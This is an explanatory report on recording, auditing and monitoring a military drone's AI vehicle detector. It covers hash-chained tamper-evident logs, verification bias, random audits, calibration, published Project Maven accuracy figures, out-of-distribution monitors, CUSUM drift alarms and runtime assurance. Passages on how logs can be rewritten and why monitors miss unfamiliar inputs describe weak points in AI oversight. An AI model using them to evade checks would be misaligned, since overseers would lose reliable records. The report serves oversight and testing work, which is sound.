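A recorder needs a ring buffer to save what happened just before an event. This is a fixed block of memory in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. A buffer that holds 30 seconds of uncompressed video needs about 5.6 GB. When a trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent storage. Useful triggers for the vehicle detector would include an analyst rejecting a box, a score between 0.4 and 0.6, and a departure from the ODD. Ten clips an hour would take 56 GB, about a twelfth of the space needed for the full video.

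In event-triggered capture, a trigger can fire only on something the software detects. The truck under the net scored 0.12, so none of these triggers would have fired, and the buffer would have overwritten the frame long before the patrol reported. The recorder should therefore also save some full frames on a schedule that does not depend on the model's output. One frame a minute adds about 370 MB an hour. If a truck stays in view for 40 seconds, this schedule captures it about two times in three.

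Continuous compressed video would fill the gaps between those frames. At 8 megabits a second it takes 3.6 GB an hour, which most drones could store. But compression removes fine detail, and recognising a truck 15 pixels long may depend on that detail. When the investigator runs a compressed frame through the model, the score may differ from the one produced in flight.

Recording can also disturb the system. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) warns that on platforms short of space, weight or power, it is difficult to observe how a system functions without distorting it. Writing uncompressed video at 187 MB per second could slow the detector on a small computer. The army should run its acceptance trials with the recorder on, in the same mode that crews will use in service, or it will be testing a slightly different system. Most of the recorded data will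 have to stay on the drone until it lands, since links from the field can rarely carry this much.

### Clocks and tamper-evident logs

The drone, its camera and the analyst's workstation may each have a separate clock. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day. Suppose an analyst accepts a box two seconds after it appears, but the workstation's clock is three seconds behind the drone's. The combined log will show the analyst accepting the box one second before it appeared. An investigator could not tell from those times whether the analyst really looked at the box.

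Satellite navigation signals give all the machines a common time, but an enemy can jam them. A recorder can prepare for this by regularly logging the difference between its own clock and the others. Numbering the frames also helps, because a bounding box stored with its frame number can be matched to the right image even if every clock is wrong.

The owner must also be able to show that nobody has altered the log. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, the recorder calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

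hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint before it, and H is the hash function. If someone later changes a score from 0.12 to 0.62, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Each fingerprint from the widely used SHA-256 function takes 32 bytes, so a chain with one entry per frame adds only about 3.5 MB an hour.

Someone who controls the recorder could alter an entry and then recalculate the rest of the chain. To guard against this, the recorder must regularly send its latest fingerprint to a separate organisation to keep. Someone could still rewrite or delete entries made after the last fingerprint was sent. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If an altimeter is faulty, the log will contain wrong heights even though the chain is intact.

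### Inferring internal states from outside

Sometimes the army cannot install instruments. Tate and Sparrow note that a vendor may see them as an attempt to obtain intellectual property outside the contract. In *A Software Tool for Evaluating Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2021), Homaifar, Karimoddini and colleagues expected this problem to grow as the military buys more commercial products with closed software. Their team, from North Carolina A&T State University and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, built a tool that infers a drone's internal states from external data, without modifying the drone.

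The tool was tested on simulations of a Georgia Tech system in which several drones search an area together. When one drone finds a possible target, it may need another team member to confirm it. The tool reads the drone's location, heading, rate of turn and airspeed, along with scenario details such as visibility, light and the target's true position.

One part of the tool learns rules for identifying the drone's mode, such as flying a search pattern or surveying a target. Another uses rules from experts and published papers to estimate how well the drone's vision should perform in the conditions, which can help a tester understand why the drone missed a target. A display compares the drone's estimate of the target's location with the true location in the simulation.

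Homaifar and colleagues report that the mode-inference model reached the accuracy they wanted with about 9,000 training examples, and that the vision model classified the drone's performance very well. They give no accuracy figure for either. The team also made mode inference considerably easier by training the model on the correct rules for changing modes, which the drone's developer had published. They chose this drone partly because they could check their inferences against its internal logic. A vendor of closed software would provide neither the rules nor a way to check the inferences, so the test does not establish that the tool would work on closed software, the case that motivated it.

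In the test system, a drone may stop searching and start circling because it has finished the search, run out of time, run low on battery or received an order to abort. The flight path can look much the same in each case, so the reason is hard to infer from the path. The team needed a separate classifier to distinguish a finished search from an expired time limit.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes the stricter position that inputs and outputs are enough to verify how a system behaves, but that judging how it chooses its goals or applies rules requires access to its internal knowledge and reasoning. The drone experiment does not refute this, because its designers already knew which modes existed and each mode affected how the drone flew. The vehicle detector left no such trace outside the system when it missed the truck. Where a vendor refuses access, inferring the internal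 state from outside is still useful, as long as testers treat the result as a hypothesis.

### What the guidebook leaves to each programme

The Department of Defense lists four drawbacks of cognitive instrumentation. It makes testing more complex and requires specialised tools and expertise. It can generate more data than analysts can manage. Building the internal framework can be expensive, particularly in specialist engineering and software. Finally, instrumentation may not make a system with AI components understandable, so testers may still need separate methods for explaining models.

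Tiered storage reduces the amount of data, but someone still has to decide what to keep, and there is little guidance on how. The guidebook says "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation and refers readers to a 2019 survey paper on explainable AI. It gives no standard list of signals, no log format and no minimum period for keeping records.

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues described work on cognitive instrumentation as just beginning. Seven years later, the guidebook still called it an "emerging solution". For now, each programme has to write its own list of signals to record. Unless programmes agree on common formats, analysts will have to learn to read each system's log separately.

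## How can accuracy be measured in operations when the truth is rarely known?

To measure the vehicle detector's accuracy in operations, the army needs ground truth as well as logs. In war it gets ground truth late, for few cases, and mostly for cases where someone acted on the detector's output. It can still estimate how many vehicles the detector misses by checking a random sample of frames in which it found nothing. Several methods get more information from a small number of checks, but each relies on an assumption that changed conditions or enemy action can make false. Armed forces have published very few accuracy figures from the field, and most lack the counts and definitions needed to judge them.

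### Why ground truth is scarce

In operations, unlike in the acceptance trial, somebody has to find out afterwards what was there. After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, using later images and reports to work out what the weapon hit. They cannot inspect an object in enemy territory up close. Cloud can hide the site for days, the enemy may tow the wreck away, and a burnt-out truck can look much like a burnt-out tractor.

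Checking also takes people. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, says that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. If one check took an analyst half an hour, 5,000 checks would take more than 300 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Meanwhile, Hegseth reduced US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times, citing Politico. The team's findings could have revealed cases in which a supposed military target was something else, although its job was not to grade AI models.

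Sometimes the data needed for a later check no longer exist. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says the Maven team learned while trying to build a submarine-finding algorithm that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The National Academies committee says commercial tools for maintaining models are often designed for a constant fast connection, which most Air Force units in the field will not have.

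One remedy is to collect labels as crews work. In August 2023, Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine recommended that defence systems automatically record their outputs, users' feedback and, where possible, what happened as a result. Maven's early users already did part of this by correcting objects that the software had mislabelled. According to IBTimes UK, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, told reporters that the first five days in a new place were important for refining the algorithm, because the place might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training video. Such corrections take little effort, but analysts mostly correct what the software has marked on the screen, so the corrections tend to leave out vehicles it missed.

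For an AI planning aid, there may be no ground truth to collect. A staff carries out at most one of the plans it receives, so nobody learns how the others would have turned out, and experts have to judge them. Breaking Defense reports that the errors in the Air Force's AI-written plans were subtle, which takes more expertise to correct.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a system's output influences which cases people check. Suppose the army strikes 60 objects that the detector boxed and is able to assess 50 of the strikes. Of those 50, 45 hit military vehicles and 5 hit something else. The army can estimate that about 10 percent of its engagements rested on false detections, if the 10 strikes it could not assess were similar to the rest.

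The army cannot use these checks to learn how many vehicles the detector missed. Because the army only assessed places where the detector had drawn a box, it would have found the same 45 vehicles and 5 other objects whether the detector had missed 5 vehicles that month or 500. Anyone who calculated a hit rate from the assessed cases would conclude that the detector had found 45 out of 45 vehicles.

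The 10 percent also does not describe the detector's boxes as a whole. Before each strike, an analyst had accepted the box and the targeting cell had chosen the target. If they did their jobs well, they removed many false detections, so the share of false ones among all boxes is higher.

Medical researchers have studied this problem because doctors rarely perform a biopsy on someone whose scan looks normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But doctors checked three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a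 tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling up the biopsy results to each full group gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detected only about 57 percent of all cancers.

This correction works if only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A military version would often violate that condition. Woodland hides vehicles from both the detector and the people who come to check, so the army would have the fewest checks where the detector misses the most.

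*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a method look too good at both finding disease and ruling it out. An army would make this mistake if it sent a second drone to inspect every box but only had an analyst re-examine the empty frames.

### A random audit

To estimate the misses, the army has to look where the detector found nothing. It can use the frames that the recorder saves on a fixed schedule, whatever the detector's output.

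Suppose that, in one month's scheduled frames, the detector made 900 detections that the army has confirmed as military vehicles. In another 10,000 frames it drew no box. Auditors pick 500 of these at random and compare them with sharper images of the same ground. Five of the frames each contain one missed vehicle. The estimates are

missed vehicles ≈ 10,000 × 5/500 = 100

hit rate ≈ 900 / (900 + 100) = 90 percent

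With only five finds, chance has a large effect on the estimate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 5 finds in 500 is about 0.32 to 2.3 percent of frames, or 32 to 232 missed vehicles. The hit rate could therefore be about 80 to 97 percent, so the army can't tell whether its claim of at least 90 percent is true. If auditors checked four times as many frames (2,000) and found 20 missed vehicles, the interval for the hit rate would be about 85 to 94 percent, roughly half as wide.

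The interval measures only the effect of chance. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The auditors chose at random from all 10,000 frames, including those for which sharper images are hard to get.
- They found every vehicle in the frames they checked. If they found only four in five, the best estimate would be 125 missed vehicles and a hit rate of 88 percent.
- Each frame gives separate information. If the same parked truck appears in 40 frames because the drone was circling, the army has much less evidence than the count suggests.
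- The frames with boxes contain no additional missed vehicles. When the detector boxes three trucks in a convoy of four, this audit will not find the fourth.
- The 900 confirmed detections really are vehicles, and analysts did not wrongly reject others.

The auditors should publish the five finds along with the 90 percent, because a corrected rate can depend on very few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected rate from 77 to 87 percent. The vehicle audit's rate would change less, to 92 percent with four finds or 88 percent with six. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening 5,000 people and verifying the results of only a tenth of them. Their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value of the accuracy measure only 77 percent of the time.

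### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors does not show there are none. Cronin and Vickers discuss a cervical cancer study whose corrected rate was 100 percent because the study had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered it to 70 percent.

A simple calculation called the rule of three gives a limit. If each of n independent checks has a probability p of revealing an error, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

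p ≈ 3/n

If the auditors had found no missed vehicle in 500 frames, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of frames contained one. That would mean fewer than 60 missed vehicles in the 10,000 frames and a hit rate above about 94 percent. To show that an error occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, an army needs about 3,000 checks without an error.

Finding no errors in 300 checks suggests an error rate below 1 percent (3/300) only if the checks are independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 300 frames, but if they all show the same empty field, the army has roughly one observation. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames from each site and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 frames from each of ten sites and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 frames count as about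 19 independent checks, which raises the limit to about 15 percent. An audit that finds no errors can't be used to estimate ρ, so the safest approach is to take few frames from each of many sites.

The rule also depends on future cases resembling the ones that people checked. If the enemy starts using a new camouflage net in June, an audit from May does not measure how well the detector finds vehicles under it. Alarms for changed conditions can show the army when to repeat an audit, but the army still has to obtain the new labels.

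### Weighted sampling

Auditors find more errors for the same effort if they sample more heavily from frames where errors are likely. They then correct their estimates for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 frames contain a box that scored at least 0.1 but below the display threshold. The auditors check 200 of these frames and 300 of the other 9,000.

Each missed vehicle then counts for one divided by the probability that auditors would select its frame. A suspicious frame had a 1 in 5 chance, so a find there counts as 5. Any other frame had a 1 in 30 chance, so a find there counts as 30. If the auditors find 14 missed vehicles in the suspicious frames and one elsewhere, the estimate is

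14 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 100

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one audit to another, falls from about 43 vehicles in the simple random audit to about 34. A simple random audit would need about 800 frames to reach the same standard error.

The method fails if some frames have no chance of selection. An army might stop checking the 9,000 ordinary frames because auditors rarely find anything there. It would then estimate 70 missed vehicles and never learn about the other 30, including those the detector had failed to notice at all. The auditors must also know the selection probabilities. If analysts flag frames because they look interesting, nobody can work out the right weights.

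### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses a second model to guess the truth for every frame, and human labels to correct its guesses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method and tested it on data from fields such as astronomy, ecology and remote sensing. For an average, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(X′) − (1/n) Σ [f(X) − Y]

Here f is the second model's prediction, X′ is the N unaudited frames, X is the n audited frames, and Y is what the auditors found. The first term is the average prediction over the unaudited frames. The second term subtracts the average prediction error, measured on the audited frames.

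Suppose the army has a large model that is too slow to run on the drone. Running on the ground, it flags 114 of the 9,500 unaudited frames, or 1.2 percent, as containing a missed vehicle. Among the 500 audited frames it flags 6, which are the 5 that do contain one and 1 that does not. It therefore flags 0.2 percentage points too many, and the corrected estimate is 1.0 percent, or 100 missed vehicles in 10,000 frames. The 95 percent interval is

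± 1.96 √(V(f − Y)/n + V(f)/N)

where V is the variance. In this case it comes to about 45 vehicles either way. The equivalent formula for the 500 labels alone gives 87. The gain comes from the accuracy of the second model, since the less its errors vary, the smaller the first term under the square root.

The figure of 45 is less certain than it looks, because the army has estimated the model's errors from a single mistake. This formula is reliable for large samples, but even 500 labels may be too few when errors are rare. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions of the method that do not depend on large samples.

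A poor second model can make the interval wider than it would be with labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions in both parts of the formula by a number, λ, chosen from the data. The estimate ignores the predictions when λ is 0 and matches the original formula when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that, for any fixed λ, the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

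This method does not help if the audited frames come from a different population than the rest. Suppose auditors can check only frames from territory the army holds, while the enemy uses its new nets behind its own lines. The second model's average error in friendly territory is then the wrong correction for enemy territory. The interval will still look narrow because the formula does not account for the difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain kinds of shift between audited and unaudited frames, but the army would have to know which kind it faced.

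### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the AI processes live data while people do the same job without seeing its output. The army then compares the AI's results with theirs. It can do this before it relies on the detector, or later by hiding the detector's boxes on one in ten flights, chosen at random.

Suppose analysts find 200 vehicles in a week of video without any help. The detector, running in the background, also finds 200, and 170 of them are the same vehicles. It found 170 of the analysts' 200, which gives a hit rate of 85 percent. Ecologists use the same comparison to count animals that they catch twice. The estimated total is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap:

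200 × 200 / 170 ≈ 235

Together, the analysts and the detector found 230 different vehicles, and both appear to have missed about 5 others. Someone must confirm that the detector's 30 extra finds are real before anyone relies on this estimate.

The calculation assumes that a vehicle the analysts miss is no harder than average for the detector to find. That is unlikely when vehicles are camouflaged, because camouflage hides them from both the analysts and the detector. If nets hid another 50 vehicles from both, the true total would be about 285 and the detector's hit rate would be about 70 percent.

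Reviewing only the disagreements saves work. The National Academies committee describes self-driving car systems that selectively record data when the AI and the driver disagree. For the vehicle detector, that would leave 60 cases to check in the week. But reviewers would never see the cases where the analysts and the detector made the same mistake. Silent running also provides independent evidence only until analysts can see the boxes, which may influence what they report.

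### Confidence scores and calibration

The cheapest estimate needs no new labels. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a vehicle. For a calibrated model, the expected share of correct boxes is just the average score:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If the detector is well calibrated, about 900 of 1,000 boxes with an average score of 0.9 should be correct. To test this, the army sorts the boxes it has checked into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were correct. If 200 boxes scored about 0.9 in haze and only 140 contained vehicles, the detector is overconfident in haze by about 20 percentage points.

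The method can fail badly. Averaging the scores from the Air Force's experimental missile recogniser would have produced an accuracy estimate of about 90 percent, when the true figure was about 25 percent. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said that the program being "confidently wrong" was more worrying than its low accuracy.

Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine argues that calibrated scores would let people who move between systems interpret results in the same way, and that the scores, once validated, could help test a system in different operating conditions. But new conditions can make the calibration inaccurate, so the army has to check it again with labels from the new place. Scores can therefore reduce the number of labels the army needs but can't replace them.

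A detector can also be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gives every box a score of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an analyst decide which boxes to trust. The average score of the boxes on the screen also doesn't show how many vehicles the detector missed.

### Published field and exercise figures

For outsiders to check an accuracy figure from field use, its publisher would need to give the model version, the place and dates, what counted as correct, how many cases people checked, and how they established the truth. The publisher would also need to provide a test result based on the same definition of correct, for comparison. None of the published figures described here comes with all of this information.

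Maven's first deployment shows how much the definition of accuracy matters. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if they cover different weeks or algorithms, or if one measures how many objects were found and the other how many detections were false. Neither source gives enough detail to tell.

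In the clearest comparison between places, *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This drop is larger than the vehicle detector's in the hazy valley, but the review does not define success or give the number of cases. It also reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it entered use in Ukraine. At that rate, analysts would have to reject 1,000 false boxes in an area of 100 square kilometres. Without the number of correct detections, nobody can calculate what share of the boxes was false.

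Few figures compare the AI with people. The main example is Pentagon data showing accuracy of about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, but these figures reached the public through a press report. Manson's book also describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. The demonstration is useful, but the team chose the video because a human had been slow. A fair comparison would also include videos in which the human was quick.

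For AI on the weapon itself, the public evidence is mostly testimony. In the machine-made transcript of her interview with Bateman, Manson says that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the US drones she investigated, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged, but he gave no counts.

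Exercises ought to be a better source, because the organisers know where they have put the targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which helped develop the Maven Smart System. Troops start with simple simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets, while developers revise the software in 90-day cycles. Soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Probasco gives no accuracy figures and says it would not be appropriate to publish details of the system. The main published result is that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This measures efficiency, and a cell could achieve it even if some of the targets it chose were wrong.

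Raven Sentry, the attack-warning tool in Afghanistan, has one of the fuller public accounts. Spahr (2024), who took part in the project, reports in *Raven Sentry* that analysts judged the tool to be about 70 percent accurate in October 2020. In testing, it was sensitive to more than 41 insurgent attacks in five provinces with a history of violence, usually with over 48 hours' warning. Spahr does not define accuracy or say how many warnings were false alarms, though the team deliberately accepted some.

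Even a complete count of Raven Sentry's false alarms would be hard to interpret. Its warnings helped operators decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft. If insurgents saw the aircraft and called off an attack, a correct warning would look like a false one. The training data also had a gap. The team identified past attacks from press reports, so attacks the press had not covered were less likely to be included.

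Secrecy helps explain why there are so few figures. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt for years from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public ask for government records. The Pentagon may hold better measurements than it has published, but outsiders cannot check.

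## What can a monitor detect while the system is running?

A monitor can detect that a camera frame is unlike the ones the model learned from, that the vehicle detector's output has shifted over several days, or that an aircraft is about to cross a height limit. It can't establish whether the detector is right about a particular object, because ground truth isn't available during the flight. The evidence is strongest for monitors of physical limits, which the US Air Force has tested on a fighter jet. Monitors that flag unfamiliar images are much less reliable, and most of their alarms are false when such images are rare.

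### Checking conditions against the ODD

The simplest monitor compares current conditions with the written ODD. For the vehicle detector, it could check:

- height above the ground, from a laser altimeter
- daylight, from the clock and the drone's position
- snow, from the day's weather report
- terrain, from a land-cover map
- camera health, from the sharpness of the frames and the number that arrive each second.

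Camera health is not part of the ODD, but a check of sharpness would have caught the wet lens that hid a truck.

Such checks help teams meet two requirements in the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, which are to define the ODD clearly (paragraph 177) and to demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when its inputs fall outside it (paragraph 171). The army could program the analyst's screen to hide the detector's boxes whenever a check fails, then fly above 1,500 metres to show that the boxes disappear.

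An auditor can easily understand a rule like "no boxes above 1,500 metres". But these checks cover only the factors someone listed, so a truck under a new type of camouflage net would pass all five. They can also miss untested combinations. For example, a hazy flight at 1,500 metres passes every check even if the testers never flew at that height in haze.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

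Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that differ from the training data, without needing a list of possible differences. One common method uses the model's features, the numbers that one of its last layers computes from an image.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula, called the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers first calculate the average features of each class in the training data, such as trucks, and how much those features vary. For a new image x with features e(x), the distance is

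D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here μ_c is the average for class c, Σ describes how the features vary, and min_c selects the closest class.

Suppose a model has only two features, which vary independently. For trucks, the first has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Assume that trucks are the closest class to both images below. An image with features (9, 2) has a distance of (4/2)² = 4. An image with features (5, 4) has a distance of (2/0.5)² = 16. The second image differs less from the average in raw numbers, but it is more unusual because the second feature rarely varies that much among trucks.

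The army then chooses a threshold. If the features of familiar images follow a bell curve, 99 percent of those images have a distance below about 9.2 in this example. A threshold of 9.2 flags the second image but also wrongly flags about 1 percent of familiar ones. Another common method ignores the features and flags any image for which the model's highest class score is low.

Li and colleagues argue that neither method determines whether an image comes from a different distribution from the training data. The first measures how unusual the image's features are, and the second measures how uncertain the model's choice among its known classes is. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537,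 where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen dog as more unusual than a randomly chosen image from the familiar classes.

Larger networks had similar trouble. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained a separate classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using the networks' features. A real monitor could not be trained this way, because nobody can collect examples of unexpected inputs beforehand. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information.

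In other cases the information was present, but irrelevant features obscured it. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an army would have to know what new object the enemy was going to field to choose the right features.

Li and colleagues also found that larger models, groups of models and extra training on unusual examples do not remove the underlying problem. Their reasoning applies to military imagery, although their figures do not, because they used everyday photographs. A model trained to find military vehicles in farmland may never learn what distinguishes a truck from a combine harvester. The harvester that scored 0.91 could have features much like a truck's, in which case the monitor would not flag it.

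### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not give the probability of an error. A detector may easily find a truck in a colour it has never seen, yet miss a fifth of the vehicles in haze even though its training data contained plenty of haze.

Suppose the army later checks 10,000 frames and finds that the detector made an error in 30 of the 200 frames the monitor had flagged and in 400 of the other 9,800. The error rate is 15 percent in flagged frames and about 4 percent in the rest, so the flag is useful. But a commander who took the absence of a flag as evidence of accuracy would overlook 93 percent of the frames with errors.

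To convert distances into error probabilities, the army would have to calibrate them against checked frames in each new place, as it does with confidence scores.

### When most alarms are false

Rare events cause another problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 frames really are unfamiliar. The monitor detects 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of familiar ones, which is far better than the methods in the dog experiment. The expected numbers are

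real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 8.7 percent

Fewer than one alarm in ten is real, because familiar frames, which can only raise false alarms, far outnumber unfamiliar ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 frames were unfamiliar, the same monitor would raise 950 real alarms and 90 false ones, so 91 percent would be real. An alarm from the same monitor is therefore stronger evidence where unfamiliar frames are more common.

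If the monitor checks one frame a second, 10,000 frames take about 2 hours and 47 minutes, and the analyst gets an alarm every 91 seconds on average. Checking each alarm for 20 seconds would take 36 minutes of the flight, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. An analyst under time pressure will probably start dismissing alarms unread, including real ones. The army could raise the alarm threshold, which would reduce false alarms but also detection. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent and the detection rate to 70 percent, there would be about 7 real alarms and 10 false ones, but the monitor would miss an average of 3 unfamiliar frames instead of 0.5.

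Requiring several flagged frames in a row may also help. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only once in a million. But a strangely shaped pond stays in view for many frames and can set off the alarm in all of them, so the real improvement will be smaller.

The base rate also limits what the alarm log can prove. If a log has 109 alarms, an auditor who knew the false-alarm rate could subtract the expected 100 false alarms, leaving only 9 to suggest that crews met unfamiliar conditions. But even if false alarms are independent, their number can vary by about 20 in either direction by chance, so the log is consistent with no unfamiliar frames or with more than 25. To make the log useful as evidence, the army must save the frame behind each alarm and have someone check at least a random sample of them.

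### Watching outputs over several days

A problem may be too small to notice in a single frame or on a single day, but still show up over a week. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be likely by chance:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is today's measurement, m is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it. When S rises above a limit h, the monitor raises an alarm.

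The measurement has to be available without ground truth. For the vehicle detector, the army could use the percentage of boxes that analysts reject each day. Suppose this is normally 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The army sets k to 1 and h to 8, so it adds x − 11 to the sum each day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
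| Boxes rejected (%) | 11 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| x − 11 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The rejection rate starts rising on day 5, and the alarm goes off on day 10. A simpler alarm, triggered when a single day's rate exceeds 16 percent (three standard deviations above normal), would not have gone off at all.

With h set to 4, the alarm would have come on day 7, but a lower limit also produces more false alarms. If the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives the averages below.

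| Limit h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 40 | about 4 |
| 8 | about 340 | about 8 |
| 10 | about 940 | about 10 |

The false-alarm figures apply to a single measurement. An army that ran 20 independent sums with h at 8 would get a false alarm about every 17 days. The allowance k absorbs a lasting rise of less than 1 point, so the sum does not climb steadily and the alarm could take months.

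An alarm shows that the rejection rate has changed, but not why. The detector may have become worse, the harvest may have begun, or a stricter analyst may have joined the unit. If analysts get tired and accept everything, the rate will fall and this sum will stay at zero. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect that. Neither sum is likely to reveal the problem in the hazy river valley, where the detector missed more vehicles, because analysts can't reject a box that never appeared. To detect missed vehicles, the army would have to run the test on results from its random audits.

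The army should also keep m fixed until somebody has investigated the change. If software recalculates the normal average from the previous week's data, the average will gradually shift to match a worse detector, whose performance will then count as normal.

### How runtime assurance enforces a limit

Rejection rates are only indirect evidence of performance, but an instrument can measure a vehicle's speed or height directly. Direct measurement makes it possible to enforce a limit as well as raise an alarm.

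Runtime assurance has four parts. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, chooses the vehicle's actions. A simpler monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. A switching rule determines when to override the controller, and a backup controller that engineers have already verified brings the vehicle to a safe state. The Department of Defense describes this as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same intervention.

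This approach is attractive because engineers need to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that proving an autonomous controller safe by conventional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours.

Consider an uncrewed truck travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 4 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

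v × t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes while the wall is still at least 60 metres away, before the truck gets dangerously close. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about two aircraft that are still a safe distance apart but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

A real rule needs a margin. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the truck can travel 2 metres between checks. If the range sensor can also be wrong by 3 metres, the switching distance should be at least 65 metres.

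The calculation also depends on the assumed braking rate. On wet ground the truck might slow by only 2 m/s², which would raise the stopping distance to 110 metres. A monitor that still used 60 metres would brake when its rule required, but the truck would still hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. If the sensor didn't detect the wall, the monitor would never intervene.

The backup can itself be dangerous in war. Stopping is usually safe on a test range, but a truck that stops in the open under fire becomes an easy target. An aircraft can't stop, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre it can keep flying.

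Systems also differ in how they intervene. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish switching, in which the backup takes over briefly, from filtering, which changes the controller's commands only as much as necessary. In a latched design, the backup stays in control until the system meets set criteria, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. If d is the distance to the wall and b means that the brakes are on, the truck's rule is

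G ( d ≤ 60 → F[0, 0.5] b )

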